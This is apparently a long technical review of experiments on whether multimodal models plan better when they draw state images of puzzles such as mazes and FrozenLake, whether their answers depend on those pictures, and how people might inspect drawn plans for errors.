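The wording of the prompts may explain part of this. The text-only maze prompt asks the model to describe its reasoning before it answers, while the step-by-step prompt forbids any explanation. A model that draws its states therefore can't also reason in writing, which may account for some of the loss. The step-by-step prompt for Sokoban also mistakenly states that only the blue dot may move, although the puzzle has a person and a box but no blue dot.

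Zhu and colleagues tested the harder puzzles only with oracle images, which they also gave to models that can read pictures but can't draw them. The table shows percentage scores for easy, medium and hard mazes, in that order.

| Model | Text only | Oracle states | Oracle grid | Oracle states with a grid on each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100, 83, 74 | 100, 27, 0 | 100, 77, 72 | 100, 97, 50 |
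| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75, 20, 24 | 90, 23, 0 | 100, 93, 82 | 100, 60, 22 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 70, 3, 0 | 50, 3, 0 | 100, 100, 98 | 100, 100, 92 |
| LongCat-Next (unified) | 10, 0, 0 | 13, 0, 0 | 60, 13, 0 | 5, 0, 0 |

GPT-5.4 solved 74% of the hard mazes when it reasoned in words and none when it had a correct picture after every move. One likely reason is that the step-by-step method makes the model commit to each move before it has worked out the rest. A hard maze needs at least 18 right choices in a row, and a model that chose correctly 90% of the time would get 18 in a row right in only 15% of mazes. A model that reasons in words can follow a corridor to a dead end and turn back before it answers. A state image shows where the elf is, which is rarely the hard part, and the model still has to choose the direction.

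### Open models and correct pictures

The eight open unified models in the study did very badly. On easy mazes, the best of them, LongCat-Next, solved 10% with text only. Zhu and colleagues also compared how each model scored with its own coordinate grid and with a correct one, in all six families. The correct grid gave the higher score in only 12 of the 48 comparisons. They conclude that the main bottleneck is usually visual understanding, not drawing, because most open unified models fail to use even correct images.

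The evidence supports the claim that better drawing alone would not fix these models' planning, but it is weaker evidence of why they fail. Both scores are zero in more than half of the 48 comparisons, and a zero could mean either that the model misread the grid or that it read the grid correctly but couldn't plan a route.

Drawing quality clearly matters for models that score well above zero. LongCat-Next solved 20% of easy mazes with its own grid and 60% with a correct one. On Onet, it solved 5% and 60%. Nano Banana 2 did worse with its own grid than with a correct one in every family. Errors in a picture presumably hold a model back only if it can use the picture.

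### The leaked step count

In the step-by-step method, the testing program looked up the length of the shortest solution in the answer key and ran exactly that many rounds, each with one move and one picture, so the model always stopped at the right moment. Zhu and colleagues had carried this flaw over from earlier benchmarks, and they then corrected it.

The flaw became apparent when the researchers replaced the state images with random noise and some scores stayed high. Qwen3.5-2B, a small model, solved 5% of easy Parking puzzles in words and 27% with noise in place of every state image.

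Setting the number of moves in advance can help a model succeed. In Parking, a model that always slides the red car towards the exit will solve any puzzle in which nothing blocks the way, as long as the test stops it after the right number of moves. On the example lake, an elf at (2,1) is one move from the gift, so if the test allows exactly one move, a random guess succeeds a quarter of the time.

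In the corrected version, the model estimates after each round how many steps remain, and the test ends when it answers zero. The scores collapsed:

| Model and easy puzzles | With the step count | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Show-o2, Parking | 56.6% | 0% |
| LLaDA2.0-Uni, Parking | 40.0% | 0% |
| BAGEL, Sokoban | 13.3% | 0% |
| Show-o2, Maze | 11.6% | 0% |
| BAGEL, Maze | 6.6% | 5.0% |

Of the 48 corrected scores, only two are above zero. BAGEL got 5% on Maze, and LongCat-Next got 5% on Sokoban.

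The correction may be a little too severe, because a model that moves well but miscounts the remaining steps now fails too. Still, the earlier scores can't be used as evidence that state images help. The only unified models with corrected scores are the eight open ones, so Nano Banana 2's 10% on Maze still includes the benefit of the step count.

### When a wrong picture is worse than noise

In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues separately varied the quality of the pictures and the ability of the model reading them. The readers were six Qwen models of increasing capability, which drew nothing themselves. Each received an easy maze and an extra picture that was supposed to show the same maze with a coordinate grid, but was sometimes pure noise or a different maze. The table gives the share of mazes solved.

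| Extra picture | 0.8B | 2B | 4B | 9B | 27B | Qwen3.6-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (text only) | 5.0% | 5.0% | 20.0% | 25.0% | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| Noise | 0% | 1.6% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 20.0% | 60.0% |
| A different maze | 3.3% | 1.6% | 6.6% | 5.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |
| Drawn by Nano Banana 2 | 5.0% | 8.3% | 35.0% | 45.0% | 58.3% | 83.3% |
| Correct | 0% | 40.0% | 85.0% | 90.0% | 100% | 100% |

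Here B stands for billions of parameters. Qwen3.6-Plus lost 10 points when given noise and 55 when given a picture of the wrong maze. It evidently mostly disregards noise but relies on a neat picture with labelled cells. On the example lake, a labelled picture that wrongly put the hole at (1,0) would lead anyone relying on it to avoid Down, which is a safe first move. The smallest models lost little because they had solved almost nothing to begin with.

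The researchers describe three stages, in which pictures first distract, then mislead, and finally help. Qwen3.6-Plus fits this pattern on Maze and Sokoban but not on Parking, where it solved more puzzles with noise (88%) than without it (70%). There are exceptions among the other models too. On Parking, the 9B model scored 33% with noise and 42% with a picture of the wrong puzzle, both above its 25% in words. On Sokoban, the 27B model also did better with the wrong puzzle than with noise. These differences amount to about two puzzles out of 20. Noise contains no information about the puzzle, so Qwen3.6-Plus's higher score with noise on Parking suggests how much scores on so few puzzles can vary for other reasons.

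### Maze scores in *UniG2U-Bench*

*UniG2U-Bench*, one of several benchmarks that test whether unified models reason better when they draw, reports more favorable results for state images on mazes. Another such benchmark is *MentisOculi* (Zeller and colleagues, 2026), subtitled "Revealing the limits of reasoning with mental imagery".

Seven unified models tried the 100 mazes in *UniG2U-Bench* twice, once answering directly and once drawing a state image for each move:

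| Model | Direct answer | With state images |
|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 2.1 | 28.1 |
| Show-o2 | 14.2 | 17.8 |
| ILLUME+ | 6.9 | 12.9 |
| OmniGen2 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| OneCAT-3B | 8.4 | 7.4 |
| Ovis-U1 | 13.4 | 0.3 |
| MIO | 0 | 0 |

Four models improved, two got worse, and one stayed at zero. The paper takes the gains here and on sliding puzzles as a sign that drawn states can serve as an external workspace. Across the whole benchmark, which includes charts, geometry and optical illusions, drawing before answering usually lowered scores.

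There are good reasons to doubt the maze gains. The test asked for one picture per move, which reveals how many steps the solution takes. The scores must also include partial credit for individual steps, because counting solved mazes out of 100 would give whole numbers. BAGEL's 28.1 therefore doesn't mean that it solved 28 mazes. The benchmark also measures BAGEL's gain against a different model, LLaVA-OneVision, which scored an unusually low 7.5 without drawing.

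The direct answers are also a weak baseline, since the model had to reply at once while the drawing version worked through the maze one step at a time. The benchmark lacked a version that worked step by step in words, which would have separated the effect of the pictures from that of the extra steps. GPT-4o scored 32.2 without drawing, higher than BAGEL with drawing, and 39.8 with an external image generator.

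### Planners that draw nothing

Any gain from state images should be compared with what a good planner can do in words. GPT-5.5 solved 96 of 100 core mazes in Rodríguez Salgado's MazeBench, mostly by searching a text grid in writing. It solved 15 with reasoning switched off and 92 with a low reasoning setting. At the low setting, it used about 1,100 tokens per solved maze, roughly as many as it takes Chameleon to draw a single state image.

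GPT-5.5's result on the ten 20×20 mazes is weaker than its score of four out of ten suggests, because three of those four mazes had no route and it only had to say so. It found a route in only one of the seven mazes that had one. In two others, it reached its output limit before finishing. In three more, it gave the correct length but a path that did not match the answer key. The key lists at most 50 shortest routes per maze, and a large grid can have more, so a valid answer might have been marked wrong.

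Rodríguez Salgado also ran a kind of oracle test in text, replacing the picture of each maze with a correct text grid. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 31 of the core mazes from the pictures and 90 from the grids. Its difficulty was in reading the mazes, and the grids removed most of that difficulty.

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Grid*, examined this split between reading and planning by giving seven newer models the same Sokoban and maze boards as pictures and as text. None of the models drew anything. GPT-6.1 solved 62% of the Sokoban levels from pictures and 66% from text, while Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 82% and 80%. On mazes, these two models solved between 82% and 99% with either kind of input. Having to read the board from a picture makes little difference to their scores, and most of their remaining failures are bad plans, such as pushing a box into a corner where it gets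 stuck.

Smaller models failed for other reasons. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking named the position of a marked cell correctly in 23% of pictures. With row and column labels along the border, it was correct in 75%, and its maze score rose from 14% to 39%. This probably explains why a coordinate grid helped so much in VGAU-Diag, since with a grid the model doesn't have to count cells.

Results from its sister model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, suggest that poor vision does not explain every failure. After training on board-reading questions, it located cells in pictures with 100% accuracy, but its predictions of a single move's effect stayed at chance level. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model could not apply the rules to a board. Some of the open unified models that failed with correct images in VGAU-Diag may have the same problem.

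*Lost in the Grid* also contains a more favourable test of correct state images. In its interactive version, the model makes up to three moves, then receives a picture of the updated board. This feedback raised GPT-6.1's Sokoban score from 62% to 81%. But the same feedback as text raised its score from 66% to 85%, so the benefit came from learning the true state, not from seeing it as a picture. The rules were also more forgiving than in VGAU-Diag, allowing solutions up to three times the reference length.

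### Trained planners and general models

General models mostly plan no better when they draw their states, but trained planners such as ThinkMorph and the one in *Visual Planning* did much better than planners that answered in text.

Both findings can be true, because training changes what a model can do with a picture. A general model has learned to make attractive images, but in a maze it has to move one dot and leave every wall in place. Some models have never learned to edit an existing image. *UniG2U-Bench* reports that when two such models were made to draw anyway, the pictures were often chaotic, and overall scores fell by 2 points for UAE and 11 for X-Omni. A general model has also had little practice choosing a move from a picture it drew itself.

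The model learns both skills from thousands of solved examples, along with how to find routes in that particular environment. Clean pictures hardly improved the planner's results in *Visual Planning*, which suggests that drawing errors were no longer limiting it. Nano Banana 2, by contrast, gained 30 points on easy mazes when a program drew its coordinate grid.

The trained planners' gains are hard to attribute to pictures alone, because the text planners they beat often had a different base model, poorer examples or no chance to reason first. *Latent Sketchpad*, which compared words and pictures within one trained model, found only small gains from pictures. The trained planners' scores also don't show that pictures would help a model that searches in words as well as GPT-5.5 does.

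A better experiment would train three versions of one capable model on the same routes, one using words, one using state images, and one using both. It would test each version at several levels of difficulty, with the model's own pictures and with correct ones, and without revealing the number of steps. It would also need far more than 20 puzzles per level. With 400, a difference of ten percentage points would be unlikely to be due to chance.

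## Testing whether the answer depends on the pictures

Learning to draw can improve a model's planning even if the model doesn't use its drawings when it plans. For example, practice at drawing lakes might make it better at interpreting pictures of them, and it could then choose a route from the starting picture alone. A higher score therefore doesn't establish whether the drawings affected the plan, which anyone inspecting them needs to know.

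### Three separate claims

Three claims about drawn plans are easy to confuse: that the pictures improve accuracy, that the answer depends on them, and that they show why the model chose its plan. Any one can be true while another is false.

| True | False | How this could happen on the lake |
|---|---|---|
| The pictures improve accuracy | The answer depends on them | Training on pictures taught the model to read lakes well, and it now plans from the starting picture |
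| The pictures improve accuracy | They show the reason | Each picture gives the model the elf's position, but the choice of direction happens in its hidden states |
| The answer depends on the pictures | They improve accuracy | The model plans from its drawings but would have done as well from the starting picture |
| The answer depends on the pictures | They show the reason | The model reads the elf's position from the picture, then applies a preference for Down that no picture shows |
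| The pictures show the reason | They improve accuracy | A picture marks the cell closest to the gift, which is the model's real reason, but holes block the way |
| The pictures show the reason | The answer depends on them | The model settles on a route first and then marks its real reason on the picture, so deleting the picture changes nothing |

Comparing scores with and without pictures tests only the first claim. To test the second, an experimenter has to change a picture partway through a plan and watch what the model does next.

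### Changing one picture and nothing else

The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on a puzzle and save the whole trace, including the form in which each picture goes back into the model, such as image tokens or latents.
2. Choose one picture, and keep the question, the starting picture and everything the model produced before that point.
3. Remove the chosen picture, replace it with noise, or replace it with a clean picture of a different legal state.
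4. Discard everything after that picture and let the model continue.
5. Compare the next move and the final answer with those from the unaltered trace, over many puzzles.

The fourth step matters because later text can repeat what a picture showed. If the model wrote "the elf is now at (1,0)" and the experimenter left that sentence in, the model would still have the elf's position whatever happened to the picture. The experimenter should also continue the unaltered trace several times, since many models' answers vary between runs.

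Removal and noise are the easiest changes to make, but a drop in accuracy is then hard to interpret. A model that has always trained with a clear picture after each move may fail because a missing or noisy picture is unfamiliar, even if it made little use of the picture's content. Noise can also hide a model's dependence on the pictures. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.6-Plus lost far more accuracy from a clear picture of the wrong maze than from noise.

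Substituting a clean picture of a different legal state is a stronger test. The picture looks like those from training, so it is less likely to disrupt the model. If the answer depends on the picture, the model should choose the move that suits the substituted state. A disrupted model could make many different bad moves, but it is unlikely to keep choosing that one.

### Moving the elf in one picture

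Suppose the model has written "Down" and drawn the elf at (1,0), on the left edge of the three-by-three lake. The best next move is Down again, because the hole is directly to the right. The experimenter replaces this picture with one showing the elf at (0,1), on the top edge. From there the best move is Right, because the hole is directly below.

| Picture after the first move | Next move if it depends on the picture | Next move if it doesn't |
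|---|---|---|
| Original, elf at (1,0) | Down | Down |
| New clean picture of the same state | Down | Down |
| Elf moved to (0,1) | Right | Down |
| No picture, or noise | No clear prediction | Down, unless the unfamiliar input disrupts the model |

The second row is a control. If replacing the picture with a clean one of the same state changes the move, the model is reacting to the replacement itself. *Visual Planning* effectively ran this control when it gave its planner clean pictures from the environment, and the exact-match score changed by only half a percentage point.

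Substituting a picture doesn't test whether the answer depends on it if the best move stays the same. For example, moving the elf from (2,0) to (2,1) doesn't help, because the best move from both cells is Right. The experimenter should choose states with different best moves, then count how often the model makes the best move for the new picture, the best move for the old one, or neither.

In outcome prediction, the question fixes the moves, so the experimenter has to look at the final answer. Moving Down and then Right normally ends in the hole. But if the substituted picture puts the elf at (0,1) after the first move, Right takes it to (0,2), and a model that relies on the picture should answer that the elf is safe.

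When the trace contains text, changing only the picture can make the two contradict each other. Here the word "Down" now appears beside a picture in which the elf seems to have moved right, so the result partly reflects how the model handles contradictions. Changing the word as well would remove the contradiction, but then we couldn't tell whether the model followed the word or the picture.

### Removed and noisy pictures in *VBVR-Pro*

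Xu and colleagues ran removal and noise tests on SenseNova-U1, the best interleaved model they trained for *VBVR-Pro*. They changed the text or images partway through the model's output, then fed them back in for the next step. In separate tests, they changed the original input.

| Change | Overall | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.638 | 0.820 | 0.455 |
| Intermediate text removed | 0.533 | 0.661 | 0.406 |
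| Intermediate text contradicted | 0.530 | 0.670 | 0.390 |
| Intermediate image removed | 0.099 | 0.128 | 0.069 |
| Intermediate image replaced with strong noise | 0.190 | 0.307 | 0.074 |
| Starting picture removed | 0.064 | 0.077 | 0.051 |
| Starting picture flipped or rotated by 180° | 0.613 | 0.786 | 0.439 |

In the first row, the scores for familiar and unfamiliar tasks differ slightly from those in the paper's main results, but the overall score is the same.

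Performance fell far more without the intermediate image than without the text. Xu and colleagues conclude that the model actively uses its pictures and that language plays a supporting role. There is strong evidence that the model depends on the pictures in some way, but the size of the drop probably overstates how much information it takes from them.

Training the model with placeholder text barely lowered its score, so it seems to need little from the words. Yet removing the text from the model trained with it lowered the score by 0.105. Most of that loss may occur because the model wasn't trained with the text missing. The same could be true of the pictures, since training with only one image per problem also lowered the score far less than removing images from the trained model did.

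It is also unclear what the researchers removed in many of the tasks. About 70% of the suite's tasks call for only one output image, and the paper doesn't explain what counts as an intermediate image in those. If the test tasks have a similar mix, leaving the single-image tasks unchanged would probably have kept the overall score above 0.4. So the intervention must have affected most of the single-image tasks too, in a way the paper doesn't describe.

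The test with contradictory text is closer to a substitution, because it replaces a readable instruction with a different one, for example by changing "left" to "right". If the model took its directions mainly from the text, a wrong direction should hurt more than no direction. The model scores almost the same in both cases, which suggests that it mostly gets its directions elsewhere. But an average score can't show whether the wrong word redirected some individual answers.

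The introduction to *VBVR-Pro* states that replacing intermediate images can "redirect the final answer", but the paper reports no test in which a clean picture of another state replaces an intermediate one. In the closest test, the researchers flipped or rotated the starting picture and adjusted the directions in the question. The model's solutions changed to match, and the score fell only to 0.613. The model clearly uses the starting picture, but this doesn't establish that it would continue from the elf's new position if someone moved the elf in an intermediate picture.

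### Hiding the finished picture from the answer

Yang, Sikarwar and colleagues (2026) studied a different task in *How and What to Imagine?* and found that BAGEL's answers barely depended on the images it drew after ordinary training. They gave the model two overlapping views of a room and a question that required both, such as which object is closest to the desk. The model drew a new image, for example a panorama joining the two views, and then answered. They trained it on about 8,000 questions about computer-generated rooms and tested it on five benchmarks outside the training domain.

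In their blinding test, the model draws its image as usual, but the researchers block its access to that image before it starts to answer. It can then use only the original views and the question. The model and the image are the same as in a normal run, so the test changes only whether the model can use the image when answering.

They compared ordinary training with a method they call View Dropout, which hides part of the evidence during training:

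1. The software picks one of the two views and a rectangle covering half of it.
2. The part of the model that writes the answer can't access that rectangle, but the part that draws the image can.
3. The hidden evidence can therefore reach the answer only through the generated image.

The method hides nothing for the first 500 of 7,000 training steps, then hides a rectangle more and more often over the next 1,500. Average accuracy on the five benchmarks was 40.0% with this gradual start and 33.7% without it. In BAGEL, the method also has to hide both representations of the rectangle, the latents and the image encoder's description, because the model could otherwise recover the missing part from whichever one remained.

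| How BAGEL was trained | Average accuracy, five benchmarks | Effect of blinding, four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| To answer directly | 35.1% | Not applicable |
| To draw a panorama, then answer | 37.6% | Almost none |
| The same, with View Dropout | 40.0% | Larger losses on three of the four |

The middle row helps tell the first two claims apart. The model that drew panoramas scored 2.5 points higher than the one that answered directly, but it did about as well when it couldn't use the panorama, so any benefit seems to have come from learning to draw. The gain is uncertain because the confidence intervals for the two scores overlap.

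Blinding is a form of removal, so it too gives the model unfamiliar input. This makes the result for ordinary training more convincing, because accuracy hardly fell even though any disruption would have lowered it. The losses after View Dropout are harder to interpret, because that model had learned to answer with a picture available and half a view missing, whereas under blinding it had no picture and a complete view.

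The losses were also uneven. On the MMSI benchmark, Yang and colleagues found a significant loss in only one of six question categories. Accuracy fell by 10.1 points on questions about measuring or comparing things (p = 0.025). If blinding had no effect, at least one of six independent categories would still show a p-value this low about 14% of the time. A loss in this category is plausible, though, because a panorama puts the things to compare side by side.

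The researchers also measured attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes at each layer. On BLINK, another of the benchmarks, 63.6% of the answer's attention to images went to the generated image when the model had ordinary training. View Dropout raised this only to 65.2%. The blinding test suggests that the ordinarily trained model's answer hardly relied on the panorama, despite the high share of attention to the generated image, so measuring attention is a poor substitute for an intervention such as blinding.

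These results apply only partly to planning, because the rooms don't change and the model draws one image and makes no moves. Yang and colleagues say they have not tested other kinds of task. But the shortcut they describe could easily occur in a planner. The starting picture of the lake contains everything needed to find a route, and a model can track the elf by adding up the moves it has written, without looking at its drawings.

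A planner could also be trained with something like View Dropout. The software might hide the middle of the starting lake from the part of the model that writes moves, but not from the part that draws. The hole at (1,1) would then influence the moves only through the drawn pictures. The pictures would be better evidence of what the model was using, but drawing errors would also be more dangerous, because a model that left the hole out of its drawing would have no other way to avoid it. The paper acknowledges a related limit, that forcing an answer through a poor image does little good.

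### Wrong crops and wrong drawings

*On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar lack of dependence in models that zoom in on photographs. These models request an enlarged crop of the photograph and continue reasoning after receiving it, but they don't generate pictures. The researchers replaced each crop with a clean one from the wrong part of the photograph, so this test is closer to substitution than to removal. In a separate test, they had GPT-4o insert small mistakes into the written reasoning.

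On V\* Bench, which asks about small details in large photographs, mistakes in the text lowered the accuracy of the model DeepEyes by 13.1 percentage points. The wrong crops lowered it by only 1.1 points, which could easily be chance. For Pixel-Reasoner, the losses were 8.2 and 1.6 points. Liu and colleagues blame the models' reinforcement learning, which rewarded them for including crops whether or not the crops showed anything useful.

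Their own training method rewards crops that are small but enough on their own to answer the question. It increased the drop in score from wrong crops to 3.7 points, a statistically significant effect, and the drop from wrong text to 17.8 points, so the text still mattered far more. Across the models and benchmarks, they found no consistent link between how well the crops supported the answers and the answers' accuracy.

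The small effect of the wrong crops could also have arisen without any fault in the model. The model still had the full photograph, so it may not have needed the crop. The researchers also kept the written reasoning fixed while they changed the crops, and any text that followed a correct crop may already have described what was in it.

In *See2Think*, Yan, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that correct drawings didn't always help, but wrong ones still did harm. Their 1,200 problems range from geometry to robot manipulation and don't include route planning like that on the lake. The model writes an instruction, such as drawing a line or highlighting an object, and an external program edits the picture and returns it. In the corrupted version, the program returns a natural-looking picture with a relevant error. The table gives the share of problems solved.

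| Model | Text only | Drawing instructions, no picture | Edited pictures | Corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 48.0% | 44.6% | 42.3% |
| GPT-o3 | 43.5% | 40.8% | 43.8% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.0% | 58.2% | 56.2% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 38.7% | 37.2% | 35.7% | 34.8% |

GPT-5.5 scored highest without pictures, lower with them, and lower still when they were corrupted. A model's answers can therefore depend on pictures that don't improve its score. On problems about three-dimensional scenes, the average score of the four models fell from 63.6% with the ordinary edited pictures to 50.0% with the corrupted ones.

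Accuracy also understates how often the corrupted pictures mattered. They changed the meaning of 33% to 54% of answers, depending on the model, but accuracy fell by less than five points for every model. Accuracy stays the same when one wrong answer replaces another, or when improvements offset new mistakes. Some of the changes may be ordinary variation between runs, but a planning test should still count changed moves as well as solved puzzles.

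Yan and colleagues' results are limited in what they can show about unified models because an external program drew the pictures. The program often made mistakes even when it was supposed to draw correctly, with average accuracy scores between 0.59 and 0.63 out of 1, so the study compares pictures with accidental errors to pictures with deliberate ones. A unified model might also treat its own drawings differently from another program's.

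### When the pictures are the plan

In image-only planning, the answer depends on the pictures by construction because they are the only record of the moves. Replacing a finished picture therefore changes the list of moves, even if the replacement would have had no effect on what the model generated next.

Whether each new picture depends on the previous one remains untested. The model in *Visual Planning* receives all the earlier pictures, but it could in principle plan the whole route from the picture of the starting lake and use the later ones only to count its steps. An experimenter could test this by replacing the first generated picture, which shows the elf at (1,0), with one that shows it at (0,1). The model should then draw the elf at (0,2) if it continues from the latest picture, or at (2,0) if it follows its original route. A rule checker could detect the second case, because moving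 from (0,1) to (2,0) is illegal.

The substitution is cleaner here than in interleaved planning because no written move contradicts it. A step from (0,0) to (0,1) is legal, and the random walks used to train the planner include steps like it, so the altered trace should resemble its training data.

The claim about accuracy is harder to test in a planner whose plan consists of pictures, because removing them would remove the plan. Researchers have to compare it with a separate planner that answers in text, and differences in models and training then complicate the comparison, as they do in *Visual Planning*.

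Even if a model passes the substitution test, its pictures may show nothing about why it chose its moves. The same first picture, with the elf at (1,0), could come from a model that compared both safe routes, one that always starts with Down, or one that misidentifies (0,1) as a hole.

Changing the lake can help tell them apart. A second hole at (2,1) blocks the route along the bottom, so the only way to the gift starts with Right. A model that looks ahead should now start with Right, while one that always starts with Down will go the wrong way. A model that mistakenly places a hole at (0,1) will also start with Down, so ruling that out takes a separate test, such as asking the same model for a route on lakes where (0,1) is the only safe first step.

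## Inspecting a drawn plan by eye

Moving the elf in a saved picture, or blocking the model's view of it, requires access to the model. Someone who has to approve a plan often has only the trace: the original map, the pictures, perhaps some written moves, and the answer. How much that person can learn from the trace depends partly on how well people read such pictures, and there is little direct evidence on this.

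### Claims about readers

Li and colleagues say that Multimodal Visualization-of-Thought is easier to interpret than written chain of thought, and that users often struggle to follow a model's reasoning without illustrations. Their evidence is accuracy figures, image-quality scores and example traces. The quality scores matter because a wrong picture can mislead a reader, but they don't measure whether the reader notices the error.

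*Visual Planning* (Xu et al.) calls its sequences of pictures a "trackable interface". The paper gives example traces and counts of illegal transitions, which have the same limitation. Neither paper's experiments include human readers.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people find planning errors faster or more accurately with a model's state images than with text or coordinates. The closest studies use other kinds of pictures. In *ReTrace*, Felder and Miller (2025) found that people understood a model's written reasoning more accurately and with less effort from interactive diagrams than from the raw text.

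*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) comes closer because it measured error detection. In the study, 125 students checked worked solutions to school maths problems. Students who read plain text judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly and located the faulty step 66.1% of the time. Those who saw the same steps as a graph reached 85.6% and 85.2%. They were also slightly faster, but the difference was not significant.

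It is hard to know how much the graph itself contributed, because it came with colour coding, a summary of the problem and buttons for moving through the steps. Students who had these aids with ordinary text scored 80.6%, not significantly lower than those who had the graph. Nine of every ten solutions contained an error, so a student who rejected every solution would have scored 90%, more than any group's average. The paper gives the same test statistic for accuracy, error location and time, which suggests a copying mistake in at least two of them.

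Gauthier, Morin and Paull (2026), in *PerceptTwin*, asked 93 people to predict whether a robot's plan would succeed. Participants watched either a simulation of the plan or a video of the scene as the robot's sensors had mapped it. The simulation improved predictions by up to 18% for plans that failed partway, such as one in which a one-armed robot picks up a mug and then tries to open the fridge. For plans that ran to the end but might produce the wrong result, the improvement was not significant. The simulator could also display an error message when a step was impossible. A planner's own pictures include no such message and may show the impossible step succeeding.

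Readers' ratings of how clear the pictures are would not be enough to establish whether pictures help them inspect a plan. In *ImageInThat* (2025), people were more confident that a robot would understand their instructions when they used images rather than text, but the total number of errors did not differ significantly. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) cites a large study in which visual explanations did not help users tell a model's correct predictions from its incorrect ones.

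A direct test could use FrozenLake and a planner that both writes its moves and draws their results. Each reader would receive the original map and a plan, decide whether to approve it, and name the first bad step if there was one. The experimenter would randomly assign readers to one of four formats:

- the moves alone
- the moves with coordinates
- the moves with the model's own pictures
- the moves with correct pictures made by a program

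The first group matters because anyone can trace a short route on the map with a finger, and may need nothing more. Comparing the last two groups would separate the benefit of pictures from the harm caused by drawing errors. Most plans should be good, as in real use, and some of the faulty ones should have erased holes. The experimenter should count missed errors and false alarms separately.

For the study to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 75% in the share of faulty plans that readers catch, each group would need to judge about 150 faulty plans. Thirty readers per group could do this if each judged 50 plans, five of them faulty. A few more readers would be wise because judgements by the same person tend to be similar.

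### Four comparisons

Until someone runs such a test, an inspector can at least look in a sensible order:

1. **Compare each picture with the original map.** On the three-by-three lake, the hole must be at (1,1) and the gift at (2,2), unless the elf is covering it, and there must be exactly one elf.
2. **Compare it with the previous picture.** The elf must have moved one cell, up, down, left or right.
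3. **Compare that change with the stated move.** If the model wrote "Down", the elf must be one row lower. In image-only planning, this step drops out.
4. **Compare the last picture with the answer.** If the answer is a list of moves, the inspector should also check the whole list against the route in the pictures, because two different routes can end on the same cell.

The inspection starts with the map because it is the only item in the trace that the model did not produce. The model produced the pictures, the moves and the answer, so they can all contain the same mistake. A rule checker can automate these comparisons, but only if someone has written one for that environment.

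### Right and wrong pictures, right and wrong answers

The pictures and the answer can each be right or wrong, which gives four combinations. In these examples, the model writes a move beside each picture and lists all the moves at the end.

| Pictures | Answer | Example | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The elf goes down the left edge and along the bottom. The answer is Down, Down, Right, Right | None |
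| Right | Wrong | The pictures are the same. The answer is Down, Right, Right | The last picture shows the elf on the gift, but the answer leads into the hole |
| Wrong | Right | The elf is missing from the third picture. The answer is Down, Down, Right, Right | The third picture has no elf |
| Wrong | Wrong | The hole is missing from every picture. Pictures and answer both go Down, Right, Down, Right | The pictures differ from the original map |

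If the pictures and the answer are both right, the inspector can approve the plan as safe on this lake. This doesn't show that the model chose the moves because of the pictures, or that its next plan will be safe.

If the pictures are right and the answer is wrong, the inspector should reject the answer, since the elf will follow the moves rather than the drawing. The model evidently produced a safe route and then failed to use it or copy it out. This failure is realistic, since *MentisOculi* (2026) reports that current models struggle to act on visual aids even when the aids are correct.

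Wrong pictures with a right answer are less dangerous but easy to overinterpret. The inspector can confirm the moves by tracing them on the original map and may then approve the plan, though the pictures are not evidence for it. One such case can't establish that the model ignored its pictures, because it may have relied on the first two and continued correctly despite an error in the third.

Whether a model relies on its drawings can also depend on the task. In *Sketch, Don't Paint* (2026), leaving out the drawing lowered ThinkMorph's accuracy on route planning from 72.2% to 24.2%, but raised its accuracy on questions about small details in photographs from 58.1% to 64.9%. Someone who learns to disregard flawed drawings in one task could therefore be badly wrong to do so in another.

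The plan that crosses the erased hole is the easiest error to miss, because the pictures, the moves and the answer all agree. A reader can spot the missing hole only by comparing the pictures with the original map, and someone who looks at the map once and then follows the elf will not do that. In the second picture, the elf stands at (1,1) and would cover the hole even if the model had kept it.

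This error is also hard to notice because a vanished hole leaves an ordinary patch of ice, whereas a vanished elf interrupts the story. A careful reader who compares the pictures with the answer will find that they agree, and may come away more confident than a careless one, even though their agreement shows only that the model was consistent.

### Making the drawing and the moves agree

*JUICE* (October 2026) makes it possible to examine agreement between the drawn route and the written moves separately from the order in which a model produces them. Both begin as random noise. In coupled sampling, one network receives both unfinished outputs at every step, predicts the finished version of each, and adjusts each toward its predicted version. In independent sampling, neither output influences the other.

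The test used 500 mazes, each with between two and sixteen shortest routes. A pair of outputs counted as a success only if both gave the same shortest route. The model was trained in two versions, which use different networks to represent images.

| How the model produced the outputs | SigLIP2 version | DINO version |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 54.6% | 42.7% |
| Together (coupled) | 93.7% | 81.7% |
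| Drawing first, then moves | 95.2% | 82.7% |
| Moves first, then drawing | 85.3% | 59.9% |

These figures combine agreement with correctness. Two other SigLIP2 models, each trained to produce only one kind of output, give a rough way to separate them. The image-only model drew a valid route 95.1% of the time, and the text-only model wrote one 86.5% of the time. If independent sampling was about as accurate, both outputs were valid on about 82% of the mazes, so around a third of those valid pairs must have contained different routes.

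A drawn route that differs from the elf's moves is a problem for an inspector even when both routes are safe, because a person who approves the drawing has learned nothing about the moves the elf will make. The drawing can therefore stand in for the moves only if the two agree.

Inspecting a finished plan by eye doesn't reveal whether the drawing influenced the moves or the moves influenced the drawing. In one maze that researchers followed step by step, the moves were settled from the start and the drawn route changed to match them. In another, the drawing settled first and the moves changed. The finished drawing and moves look equally consistent in both cases.

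A drawing and a written list of moves can agree without either influencing the other. On 500 FrozenLake maps, the two agreed 99.6% of the time, but ties between equally short routes were always broken by the same rule in the training data. A model could therefore learn that rule separately for drawing and for writing, and still produce matching routes. The maze result is better evidence that coupling matters, because the training routes there were random and independent sampling often failed. Finding out what a particular picture contributed to a particular answer still requires an intervention.

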